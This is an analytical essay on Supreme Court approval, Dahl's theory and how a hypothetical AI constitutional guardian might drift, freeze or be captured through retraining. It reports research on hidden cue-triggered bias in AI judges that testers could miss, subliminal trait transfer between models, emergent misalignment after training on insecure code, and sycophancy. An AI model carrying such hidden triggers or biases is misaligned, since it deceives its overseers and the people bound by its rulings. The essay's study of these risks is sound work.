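Three pollsters also asked about the Court itself in July 2026. Gallup (*Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, 2026) and Marquette asked whether people approved of how the Court was doing its job, while the Pew Research Center (Van Green, *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*, 2026) asked whether their opinion of it was favorable.

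| Group | Gallup | Van Green (Pew) | Marquette Law School Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| Republicans | 58% | 69% | 74% |
| Independents | 35% | Counted with the party they lean to | 35% |
| Democrats | 12% | 25% | 22% |

Gallup's figure is the lowest since its series began in 2000, and Gallup attributes the latest fall to Republicans, whose approval dropped from 79% in September 2025 to 58%. The other two polls found much smaller drops in Republican approval, from 81% to 74% over the same period in Marquette's and from 71% in August to 69% in July in Pew's. Overall approval in the Marquette poll rose from 42% in April to 47%. The evidence that the Court's standing is low is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slumped in 2026.

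Disagreement with the rulings does not explain the gap between the parties in approval of the Court. Averaged over the 13 decisions in the Marquette poll, support was 62% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans, yet Republicans were more than three times as likely to approve of the Court. In the summer of 2025, Gallup recorded 39% approval, then a record low, after a term in which the Court had sided with the public majority in every case SCOTUSPoll covered.

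People probably judge the Court by a few cases they care about and by which side seems to control it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with a favorable opinion of the Court fell from 65% in April 2021 to 46% in January 2022, and to 28% by August 2022, after *Dobbs*. Republicans' opinion had fallen similarly in 2015, when the Court required states to allow same-sex marriage and upheld a central part of the Affordable Care Act. Gallup found that only 18% of Republicans approved of the Court that year.

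Perceptions can also lag behind what the Court does. Jessee and colleagues asked respondents to predict the Court's rulings as well as give their own views on the issues. In 2021 the average prediction placed the Court at about 0.10 on their scale, to the left of its actual position of 0.73. Democrats in particular still expected the Court to rule roughly as it had in 2020. People might be just as slow to notice a year of popular rulings. Most people don't follow the justices closely, and in July 2026 between 41% and 69%, depending on the justice, said they hadn't heard enough to have an opinion.

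Approval is therefore a poor measure of how far the Court's rulings are from public opinion. It may still affect the Court's future, because people who believe the Court is well to their right are more willing to change it. Jessee and colleagues estimate that if the average American had known the Court's true position in 2021, support for adding seats would have been 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and support for 18-year terms 0.04 higher. These effects are modest and based on correlations. Fixed terms are popular anyway, with 79% in favor in the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) in May.

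### Dahl without a lasting coalition

In *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022), the political scientists Paul Baumgardner and Calvin TerBeek argue that Dahl's views are "no longer defensible" and that their field must move beyond his 1957 article to explain the modern Court. The works they cite include Frances Lee's study of a Congress in which neither party's majority is secure, and histories of the conservative legal movement. Both subjects fit poorly with Dahl's account, in which long-lived alliances routinely fill the bench and no organised movement spends decades preparing lawyers for seats its party may get.

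*Off Balance* agrees with Baumgardner and TerBeek, and rejects the idea that appointments keep the courts tied to elections. It argues that certain features of the federal judiciary may systematically favor conservative or libertarian policies. If so, a liberal coalition that filled every vacancy would get less from the courts than a conservative coalition that did the same. The Warren Court is an obvious counterexample, though one unusual period can't settle a claim about the whole system.

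The polls do not test Dahl's theory directly, because he compared the Court with lawmaking majorities, not with the public. In 2021 the Court disagreed with both. The survey placed it near the average Republican while Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. But Democrats held all three for only two years, and Dahl never claimed that the Court adjusts that quickly.

A defender of Dahl could go further and argue that the Court can't be out of line with the governing coalition today, because his theory presupposes a lasting coalition and American voters no longer elect one. The New Deal Democrats controlled the presidency, the House and the Senate for 14 years in a row, from 1933 to 1947. Since 1969 neither party has held all three for more than four years in a row. In the simple model described earlier, a coalition facing a 6–3 court has only a 21% chance of changing the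 majority in four years at the modern rate of vacancies.

Accepting this reply means keeping Dahl's mechanism but giving up much of his theory. Dahl also claimed that long-lived alliances dominate national politics except during short transitions, and more than half a century is not a short transition. Without that claim, his conclusion that the Court is never out of line for long doesn't follow. Baumgardner and TerBeek therefore seem right that Dahl's article no longer describes the Court, even if appointments still bring a party's views onto the bench much as he said.

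Some recent rulings fit Dahl's expectation that the Court would prevail against majorities that are long gone. Three of the decisions in Marquette's 2026 list went against federal statutes on constitutional grounds: the ban on guns for drug users, the limits on coordinated party spending, and the rules protecting the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. The first two date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Congress first protected the Federal Trade Commission's members in 1914. These rulings are only weak support, though, because closely divided Congresses pass few major laws on contested issues, so the justices have few recent ones to strike down.

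Refuting Dahl would require a coalition that lasts. Suppose one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress for 16 years, long enough in the simple model for an 85% chance of changing the majority on a 6–3 court. If the Court still blocked the party's main policies at the end, Dahl would be wrong. The error would be in his arithmetic about vacancies if too few seats had opened, or in his assumption that new justices share the coalition's views if the party's carefully chosen appointees had voted against it.

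The Court had no Republican lawmaking majority to defy in *Casey*, although the Republican appointees who kept the core of *Roe* can look disloyal. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the previous twelve years and the Senate for half of them. The long dispute over child labor is stronger evidence that the Court can defy a lawmaking majority, because both parties had endorsed a federal ban before the Court struck it down.

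Testing the separate claim that the Court stays close to the public requires repeating the 2022 study's method over many terms. There are two readings near zero, from 2010 and 2020, and one of 0.73, from the first term after Barrett's appointment. If the Court remained that far to the right for another ten or fifteen years while the presidency and the Senate changed hands, it would be hard to argue that elections bring it back. In the simulations of future courts described earlier, a long conservative majority is quite likely, but the popular rulings of 2025 suggest that such a majority would not necessarily be 0.73 from the public every year.

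## What changes when one AI model replaces another

Amy Coney Barrett differed from Ruth Bader Ginsburg mainly because a different party chose her, and probably much less because she was born 39 years later. A successor AI model can differ from its predecessor for similar reasons. The developer may have rewritten the specification, as a new coalition may look for a different kind of judge. The model has usually learned from more recent text, much as a younger judge grew up in a later period. Models can also differ because of the feedback developers use to shape them after pretraining and the material they inherit from older models, though these two sources of difference have weaker human counterparts.

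### Later text

A new judge has had a different upbringing from the last, but a developer usually trains a new model on much of the text its predecessor learned from, plus whatever has appeared since. If a developer had twenty years of text, with the same amount from each year, and added one more, the new year would make up just under 5% of the total. Later text should therefore change a model's general outlook slowly, unless the developer gives recent text extra weight. However, a successor can differ at once on a particular point of law. A model whose training text ended in early 2022 learned that *Roe v. Wade* was the law, and a successor trained on later text learned that the Supreme Court had overruled it.

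The general effect is hard to measure because successive models differ in so many other ways. The best clue is an indirect one from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, they compared three open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked each version 46 policy questions from a large American election survey and placed the answers on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Before this training, two models were near the center and the third was moderately liberal. Afterwards, all three were close to the strong Democrats, having moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points. The 2024 edition of the survey gave much the same result.

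The later training shaped these models' politics more than the pretraining text did. All three comparisons held the pretraining text fixed, so they don't rule out an effect from newer text. But the results suggest that a model's "generation" is a poor guide to its views, as generation also seems to be for justices.

### Feedback

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual feedback process. The model writes four to nine answers to the same prompt, and people, or sometimes other AI models, rank them from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. The raters follow written guidance, but it contains many judgment calls, and the raters add their own.

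Probably no one chose the leftward shift. The three models come from developers in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China, who had no obvious shared reason to want a model that answers like a strong American Democrat. The shift seems more likely to have come from the raters' tastes or a general preference for answers that sound considerate. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

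Justices may want the respect of the lawyers and journalists around them, as Baum and Devins argue. Raters have a somewhat similar influence on a model, but a developer hires the raters and can replace them, and their preferences directly change the model's weights.

### AI models beside the justices

Aldahoul and colleagues also asked AI models to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be a justice, described the case and gave it three choices: either side or "Neither". The researchers found individual justices' votes for 1,444 of the cases. The other 305 were mostly unsigned or summary rulings without recorded individual votes. The researchers then placed justices and models on one line from liberal to conservative, using a method that puts those who vote alike close together. Antonin Scalia marked the conservative side and Ginsburg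 the liberal one.

The published comparison covers 15 justices and 32 models. It leaves out Sandra Day O'Connor, who took part in only 12 of the cases, and models that answered "Neither" more than half the time. All 32 models were to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and a few small models were also to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. GPT 5.4 Mini and GLM 5 Turbo were among the closest to the center.

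The models' votes in individual cases don't fit well with the liberal bench that these placements suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how evenly each model split its votes between the majority positions of the Republican and Democratic appointees. Their figures imply that the typical model's split was no more lopsided than about 55 to 45, while the typical justice sided with the majority of their own party's appointees about 92% of the time. A judge who flipped a coin in every case would also tend to end up between the two blocs, and so to the left of Roberts. The scale also has oddities, such as placing Neil Gorsuch nearer the center than Roberts, unlike most other measures.

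The models also cluster more tightly than the justices. Most agree with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because the Court decides so many cases unanimously or nearly so. Some models may also have memorized how the Court ruled, since many of the decisions were in their training text. On this evidence, swapping one of these models for another would usually move a court less on a left–right scale than swapping Ginsburg for Barrett did. It could still change many results, because two models that each split their votes evenly between left and right can do so in different cases. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, for example, had nearly the same voting score but disagreed about overruling *Roe*.

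The same models were much more partisan on the survey questions, where all of them fell on the Democratic side. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the political direction of a bill or court case is rarely obvious from its description. If that is right, an AI constitutional guardian's leanings would show most in famous disputes, such as those over abortion and guns, where each side's politics are well known.

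### From one version to the next

To compare versions, researchers must ask each one exactly the same questions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a political questionnaire to eight models in 300 configurations and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model appeared to stand. The table uses comparisons that avoid this problem, from Aldahoul and colleagues, Timoneda and Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*.

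| Models | Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Liberal minus conservative answers to real users' political questions | +8.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Answers on abortion to liberal users (10 means legal in all cases) | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 | Answers on abortion to moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Share of research papers rated worth accepting | 82% | 12% |
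| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Share of research papers rated worth accepting | 79% | 8% |

OpenAI's models became more balanced. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed less obviously. Timoneda's scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking whether abortion should be legal. In February 2026, Grok 3 mostly avoided the question but otherwise told people on both sides roughly what they wanted to hear. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped doing this for liberals but still did it for conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral answers, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so anyone who tracked only the average would have missed the change. The samples are small, with 50 conversations for each type of user and many refusals. Timoneda can't tell from outside whether xAI intended the result, although it fits Musk's public statements.

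A company can also change a model's answers without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, the latter mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI presumably did not intend all of these shifts.

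Guo's study of peer review shows most clearly how a successor's judgments can change. He had 20 models review papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives the results for a sample of 24 papers. On larger random samples, the share that the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points between the two Claude versions and by 53 between the two Gemini versions. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Chance can't explain this, since running the same Claude version twice changed the verdict on only one paper. Human reviewers gave favorable ratings in 31% of their reviews of the 24 papers, so by their standard the older Claude was far too generous and the newer one too harsh.

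Yet the two Claude versions largely agreed on which papers were better. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, whereas one human reviewer's rating has a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of two others. The versions differed in where they drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Many constitutional tests depend on such a line, including the "undue burden" test that *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* applied to abortion laws. A new AI guardian could rank a state's restrictions from mild to severe exactly as its predecessor did but strike down three times as many.

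Written instructions might not keep a new model's decisions consistent with the old one's. When Guo told both Claude versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, the older one accepted 92% of the papers and the newer one accepted 12%.

Part of the reason seems to be that the newer model finds more fault. In reviews that Guo had rewritten in neutral language, Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, while Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked a sample of these criticisms against the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A more capable guardian might likewise find more constitutional defects in the same laws and strike down more of them, even if nobody had decided to make it stricter.

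Some changes happen without a new version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that Kirgis and colleagues repeated after two months. The model's name was the same, but its mix of helpful and harmful behavior in long conversations had flipped. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in moral judgments halved within seven weeks while the model's identifier stayed the same, and the researchers found no notice from the provider. If a court's judge could change this way, the court would have trouble identifying when its doctrine had changed, and even more trouble identifying who had changed it.

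### The same case under different instructions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden changed the instructions about how to read a constitution while keeping the model weights the same. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two models from 2024 or earlier, to each write a justice's opinion on the questions behind *Dobbs* and the 2023 case on race in college admissions. Under each instruction, the two models gave the same answers as each other.

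| Instruction | Are all abortion bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule its precedent allowing race in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal, like William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall | Yes | No |
| Originalist, briefly described | No | Yes |
| Originalist, described at length | Yes | Reported inconsistently |

Under the longer description, original meaning is often unclear, and judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. A meaning counted as clear only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. This description was enough to restore the abortion right, so writing "originalist" into a guardian's specification would leave much undecided. On admissions, Coan and Surden's table reports that both models overruled the precedent under the longer description, but their text reports that both kept it.

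Given the short originalist prompt, both models also rejected affirmative action, which the prompt's writer might not have intended. Coan and Surden say that most scholars think the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows it. They suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with conservative politics. A specification that names a method could therefore also bring in the politics associated with that name.

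When the prompt named no method of interpretation, both models followed existing precedent. Coan and Surden had expected this of systems trained to predict likely text. But their prompt told the models to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, about three weeks before *Dobbs*, and that instruction favors the same answers.

Coan and Surden then gave both models standard counterarguments, and the models reversed their decisions every time. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the sample prompt they print lists arguments for only one side and ends by telling the model to rewrite its decision. A real court hears both sides, and current models may well hold their positions better. Still, a judge whom any competent lawyer could persuade to switch sides would have no stable doctrine to pass on to a successor.

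A model will use some method of interpretation even if its specification doesn't name one. *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) describes asking ChatGPT and Claude whether a state governor could move into someone's home without permission. The Third Amendment forbids housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. ChatGPT answered that the amendment didn't apply, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude read it as protecting homes from government officials in general. If ChatGPT had been the guardian, replacing it with Claude would have changed the law on this point, even though nobody had chosen a purposive reading over a literal one.

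### Two rewritten specifications

The clearest deliberate changes are revisions of the specification. Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. The named authors are the two lead authors, three other people and "several Claude models". Anthropic made the decision, with input from outsiders who reviewed the document before publication. Willison (2026) counted fifteen names on the list of external contributors, including a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. These reviewers could advise but had no vote, so the process had no equivalent of Senate confirmation.

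Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* compares Claude's constitution with the US Constitution. Both leave much to interpretation but contain some firm rules, such as the US Constitution's minimum age for members of the House and Claude's ban on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic argues that models need to apply broad principles to judge well in new situations. The law professor Michael Dorf points out that the same sentence, with "Justices" in place of "models", would be an argument against originalism, so Anthropic has in effect taken a side in an old dispute about judging. Anthropic can also revise its constitution itself, with no counterpart to the public process for amending the American one.

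OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and had retired much of the detailed guidance on style. It explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI made this decision itself, and it is unclear how much the public contributed. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users for an earlier revision, but that study was meant to check how well models followed the rules.

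That earlier revision told models to stop avoiding controversial topics, on the grounds that refusing to discuss a topic can itself be a form of agenda. Timoneda's results are consistent with the revision having worked. OpenAI's model declined to take a position on abortion in only 7% of its answers, while the five other companies' models declined in 76% to 100%. The comparison can't prove that the specification caused the difference, because the companies also train their models differently.

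Both of the 2026 revisions rely more on the model's judgment, which makes their effect on particular cases harder to predict. When a specification gives less guidance on a question, the model's answer depends more on its training text and on what raters happened to like. The developer chooses to give less guidance but doesn't fully control these other influences.

### What an older model passes on

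Human judges sometimes train their successors. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Jackson each clerked for the justice they later replaced. This training doesn't pass on a judge's views very reliably, since Kavanaugh voted to end the constitutional right to abortion that Kennedy, his predecessor, had helped preserve.

When AI developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, the new model may pick up traits that the text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, for example by telling it to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those sequences. When they ask the student about animals, it sometimes favors cats too, even though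 a person checking its training data for bias would have found only numbers.

Later researchers have disagreed about when this happens. The original team theorized that teacher and student had to start from the same weights, and the effect does appear most consistently between models with a common origin. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect needs neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, and that it can occur between models that differ in size, design or pretraining text. One model may also influence another that can't influence it in return. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the teacher's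 own.

A guardian's successor would probably learn from its predecessor's opinions. This would partly resemble ordinary precedent, since the successor could read the old doctrine and its overseers could tell it to overrule parts of it. Through subliminal learning, however, it might also absorb leanings that no opinion states, which nobody would know to overrule. The evidence for this comes from experiments on traits such as a love of cats, which is very different from a theory of free speech. These experiments also train one model on little except another's output, so the effect might be much weaker in a normal training run, where the older model's text is only one of many sources.

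### Testing a successor in advance

Presidents can read a nominee's past opinions, but they can't see how the nominee will vote over the next ten years. A developer can give the old and new models the same thousands of cases before release and look at every disagreement. This makes it harder to separate deliberate changes from by-products of retraining. If a developer finds that a successor approves far more police searches and releases it anyway, the developer has chosen that change, even if retraining produced it by accident.

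Such testing could miss some changes, because training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others. Kaplan describes a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code, which then said that AI should enslave humanity. To see whether tests would detect such a change, Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was harmful. When the model could reason before answering, it looked no worse than one trained on sound advice, even when three quarters of its training material was harmful. But with reasoning switched off, the model's behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A guardian's overseers would therefore need to test it with and without reasoning, particularly if anyone might later shorten its reasoning to save money.

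Testers would also need cases that no court has decided. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognizing, when about five acceptances were expected. On familiar Supreme Court cases, a new model could likewise look faithful to existing doctrine when it has only memorized the results.

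## Whether an AI guardian would drift with the public or freeze doctrine

An AI guardian's doctrine would change only when somebody retrained the system. It might stay where the first developers left it for as long as the system ran, or the people in charge of retraining might change it whenever they liked.

### How doctrine could freeze

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, uses the term "technological–legal lock-in" for the danger that legal doctrine will freeze. Human judges keep updating the law because they live through the same events as everyone else and because new judges replace them. When officials turn legal rules into software, the rules lose this source of change. Budgets, bureaucratic habits and lobbying grow up around the software, and Crootof thinks these could form a "technological deep state" that obstructs a new administration's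 policies. People may also forget that someone chose the rules. She compares this to the highways and railway lines that American communities built after 1948 to keep neighborhoods segregated. Many people now attribute that segregation to residents' choices.

Crootof was writing mainly about courts in which AI assists human judges, though she thinks the problem is at least as serious without a human involved. Human overrides don't solve it, because designers intend them for unusual cases, and when social norms change, the software starts to make mistakes in ordinary cases too. She proposes a legal requirement to retrain the system regularly, with a budget set aside for it.

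Part of this argument is out of date. A developer can now change a language model's behavior by rewriting its specification in plain English and training the model on it, which is much easier than recoding a body of law. But a constitutional guardian would be harder to replace than a chatbot, because officials and businesses would have planned around its rulings, and anyone who expected to lose under a successor would have a reason to oppose the change.

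In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift partly because successors understand the founders' aims differently. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its original systems and consult them whenever it suspected drift. Exact copying is already routine, since a model's weights are a file. The paper claims only that such stability would be feasible, and it depends on developers being able to give AI systems the intended goals.

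Even a guardian that developers retrain on current public opinion might change little, if the public had learned its opinions from the guardian. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this kind of loop. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which bases its answer on what the people tell it. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, the group becomes confident of a false answer whenever

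(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for the condition to hold. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give less weight to a source that speaks for a very large group, so the condition would not automatically hold for a whole country.

The researchers also looked for the loop in about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models that a website logged over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer model version. The trend bent downward at all three dates they could test. But over the full year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed downward, but only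 two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and can't yet explain the drops.

Courts can influence public opinion a little, as when support for counting late-arriving mail ballots rose after the Supreme Court allowed it. No one knows whether an AI guardian would have a larger effect. Most people would never talk to it, but they might talk every day to AI assistants trained on its opinions.

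### Freezing as the purpose of a constitution

Some people would regard a frozen guardian as a success. Crootof compares a society that adopts a constitution it can't easily amend to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. People entrench rights because they expect a future majority to be tempted to violate them. Human judges are not very good at resisting that majority if, as Dahl argued, it also appoints them. A guardian that nobody could retrain would not have this weakness.

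The words of a constitution can stay the same while the cases change. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that judges and language models both have to apply fixed texts to situations nobody foresaw, and that when past decisions support several answers, they need values to choose between them. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers can't settle everything in advance because they don't know what facts the future will bring and haven't decided what they would want in circumstances they never considered.

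A frozen guardian would still have to decide whether police may fly camera drones over private gardens, even if its constitution was written before aircraft existed. It would settle the question using values from its training. Freezing the guardian would therefore preserve its developers' way of reading the constitution as well as the constitution itself.

Even simple rules can be read in very different ways. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. Programmers who followed the letter of the law wrote software that issued about 498 tickets on average, while those who followed its intent wrote software that issued 1.5 for the same driving. A state that locked in one of these programs would freeze its programmers' interpretation of the law along with the speed limit.

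The effect of freezing doctrine also depends on the date. A guardian that froze the Supreme Court's doctrine in 1920 would still strike down federal bans on child labor. One that froze it in 1975 would still protect abortion, and one that froze it today would not. Few people would be happy with all three. Whoever decides to freeze a guardian can't know which of their own readings will later look as mistaken as the child labor decisions. Crootof also objects that freezing would privilege the "legislature of the moment" over later ones.

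Freezing doctrine matters less if people can easily amend the constitution, since they can then overrule the guardian by changing the text. Volokh (2019), a law professor who has written in favor of AI judges, suggests that a country whose judges changed less might make its constitutional law easier to change through politics. The American amendment procedure would have to become much easier. The child labor amendment of 1924 had wide support but still fell short of the three quarters of states it needed.

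### Control of retraining

An American president usually fills one Supreme Court seat at a time, while whoever controls the retraining of a single-model guardian could change the equivalent of the whole court at once. Retraining might also take only an instruction to the company that runs the guardian, whereas Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices had to go through Congress, in public, and failed.

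Volokh notes that a single program might handle all the cases in a country, so someone who corrupted it would gain far more than by bribing one judge. He imagines programmers secretly training AI justices to favor some interest only when a case contains certain cues. Testers would miss the bias if their test cases lacked those cues. The developer might also have a stake in the cases, for example if it was often sued.

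Volokh points out that human courts have similar problems, since people can bribe or threaten judges and a president can pick a justice for their vote in a particular case. He considers the dangers of AI judging serious but not decisive. He suggests letting anyone run the judging program on test cases, so that an advocacy group could check for bias without asking the government. But this would also let a rich litigant try thousands of versions of an argument until one happened to work.

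Companies, not governments, now decide how to retrain the leading models. Frazier (2026) observes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped the documents that guide these models, and that a few private actors hold this power. xAI didn't need anyone else's consent to edit Grok's instructions, which moved many of its answers to the right.

Capture and freezing could also happen together, which seems the worst case. A government could retrain the guardian to share its outlook and then ban further retraining. A coalition that held power for two years could then control the guardian's doctrine for generations. A president who fills a human court with allies can't make their control permanent, because the allies eventually die.

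### A simple model of retraining

A formula can show how the two dangers are related. It is only an illustration, and it treats a guardian's whole outlook as one number, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The selectors are whoever decides how to retrain the guardian. Each retraining produces

new outlook = (1 − a) × old outlook + a × current selectors' outlook.

Each retraining closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the guardian's outlook and that of its selectors. Doctrine freezes if *a* is 0, and the guardian fully adopts the outlook of each new set of selectors if *a* is 1. After *n* retrainings, the guardian has adopted a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ of a lasting change in the selectors' outlook.

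Setting a = 1/9 imitates a human court. If one of nine justices leaves at random, on average the bench's mean outlook moves a ninth of the way toward the newcomer's. A guardian retrained every two years with a = 1/9 would absorb half of a lasting shift in about 12 years and nine tenths in about 40. By the same formula, a human court with a vacancy every 35 months, the modern rate, would take about 17 years to absorb half.

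The table shows the effects of different values of a if retraining happened every two years. The last column assumes that selectors at −1 and selectors at 1 alternate, each holding power for eight years.

| Value of a | Share of a lasting shift absorbed in 12 years | Range of the guardian's outlook when control alternates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No movement |
| 1/9 | 51% | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| 1/2 | 98% | −0.88 to 0.88 |
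| 1 | 100% | −1 to 1 |

A low value of a filters out short-lived majorities, as slow judicial turnover does, but it also delays the response to lasting ones. The formula doesn't determine how much delay is worth accepting. People who worry most about sudden panics will want a smaller a than people who worry most about outdated doctrine.

The guardian would change more smoothly than a human court, whose median justice can stay almost still for years and then jump. Each retraining could shift the guardian's outlook a little. Its rulings would still be yes or no, so its answer to a question would flip once its outlook passed some threshold. That threshold would differ from question to question, so doctrine would probably change one issue at a time.

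How often selectors may retrain the guardian matters as much as a. With a = 1/9 and retraining every six months, the guardian would absorb half of a shift in three years instead of 12. If selectors could retrain at will, they could run twenty rounds in a row and bring the guardian 90% of the way to their own outlook. A legal limit on the size of each change would therefore do little good without a limit on the number of changes.

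The feedback that Qiu and colleagues describe would instead slow the guardian's drift. Suppose half the selectors' outlook at any time came from the guardian's own past rulings. Each retraining would then move the guardian only half as far toward independent opinion, as if a were 1/18, and the guardian would need about 24 years to absorb half of a shift in that opinion.

### Why developers can't simply choose a

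No known training method seems to let developers reliably change an AI guardian's rulings by a ninth. They could make new material a ninth of the training text, or rewrite a ninth of the specification, but neither would reliably move the rulings a ninth of the way toward a given position.

The guardian's overseers would first need to measure how closely a model follows its specification. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test AI constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported early results showing that the company's models had improved over time at following their specification but still needed work in some areas. A general score of this kind is useful, but overseers couldn't tell from it whether the last retraining had closed a ninth of the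 gap or half of it.

Training also has uneven effects. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, overseers measuring *a* would have got zero with the model's reasoning switched on and a substantial number with it off. Some changes also can't be described by one number. For example, two versions of Claude ranked research papers similarly but accepted very different shares of them.

Accidental changes would add up too. Suppose each retraining also shifts the guardian's outlook slightly in a random direction. If developers never pull that outlook toward anything, after twenty upgrades it will typically have moved about 4.5 times as far as one upgrade moves it. If each retraining also closes a ninth of the gap between the guardian's outlook and that of a steady set of selectors, the drift levels off at about 2.2 times the size of a single shift. Developers who wanted to improve a guardian's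 abilities while preserving its doctrine would therefore have to correct it repeatedly, which would again require a good measure of its outlook.

Training methods can't replace exactly one-ninth of an AI guardian, but an institution could. Nine separate models could decide cases by majority vote, and the selectors would have to replace one every two years. Volokh proposes something similar for juries, in which several differently designed programs vote so that one program's errors matter less. But existing models tend to agree with one another more than the justices do, and they learn from much of the same text. Nine models might behave almost like one, and voting wouldn't correct an error they shared. The public would also need to trust that nobody could replace all nine at once.

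### Four ways to schedule retraining

A country with an AI guardian would have to decide when to retrain it and who writes its specification. Four possible retraining schedules differ in how long a lasting change in public opinion would take to affect doctrine, who could capture the guardian, and how likely doctrine is to freeze.

| Schedule | Lag | Who could capture it | Risk of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
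| No retraining | Endless, unless people amend the constitution | Whoever trains the first model | Very high |
| New data, fixed specification | Unknown, probably long | Whoever writes the specification or can influence the training text | High |
| Specification set by the current government | One retraining | Each government in turn | Low, unless a government bans further retraining |
| Specification set by averaged or public input | About 10 to 15 years if averaged over time, otherwise short | Whoever picks the participants, words the questions or interprets the answers | Moderate to low |

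A guardian that never changed would be hard to capture after its first day, so everything would depend on the first specification and model. It would also keep every flaw, so if lawyers found a phrase that reliably won cases, they could keep using it, and the overseers could not fix this without changing the guardian.

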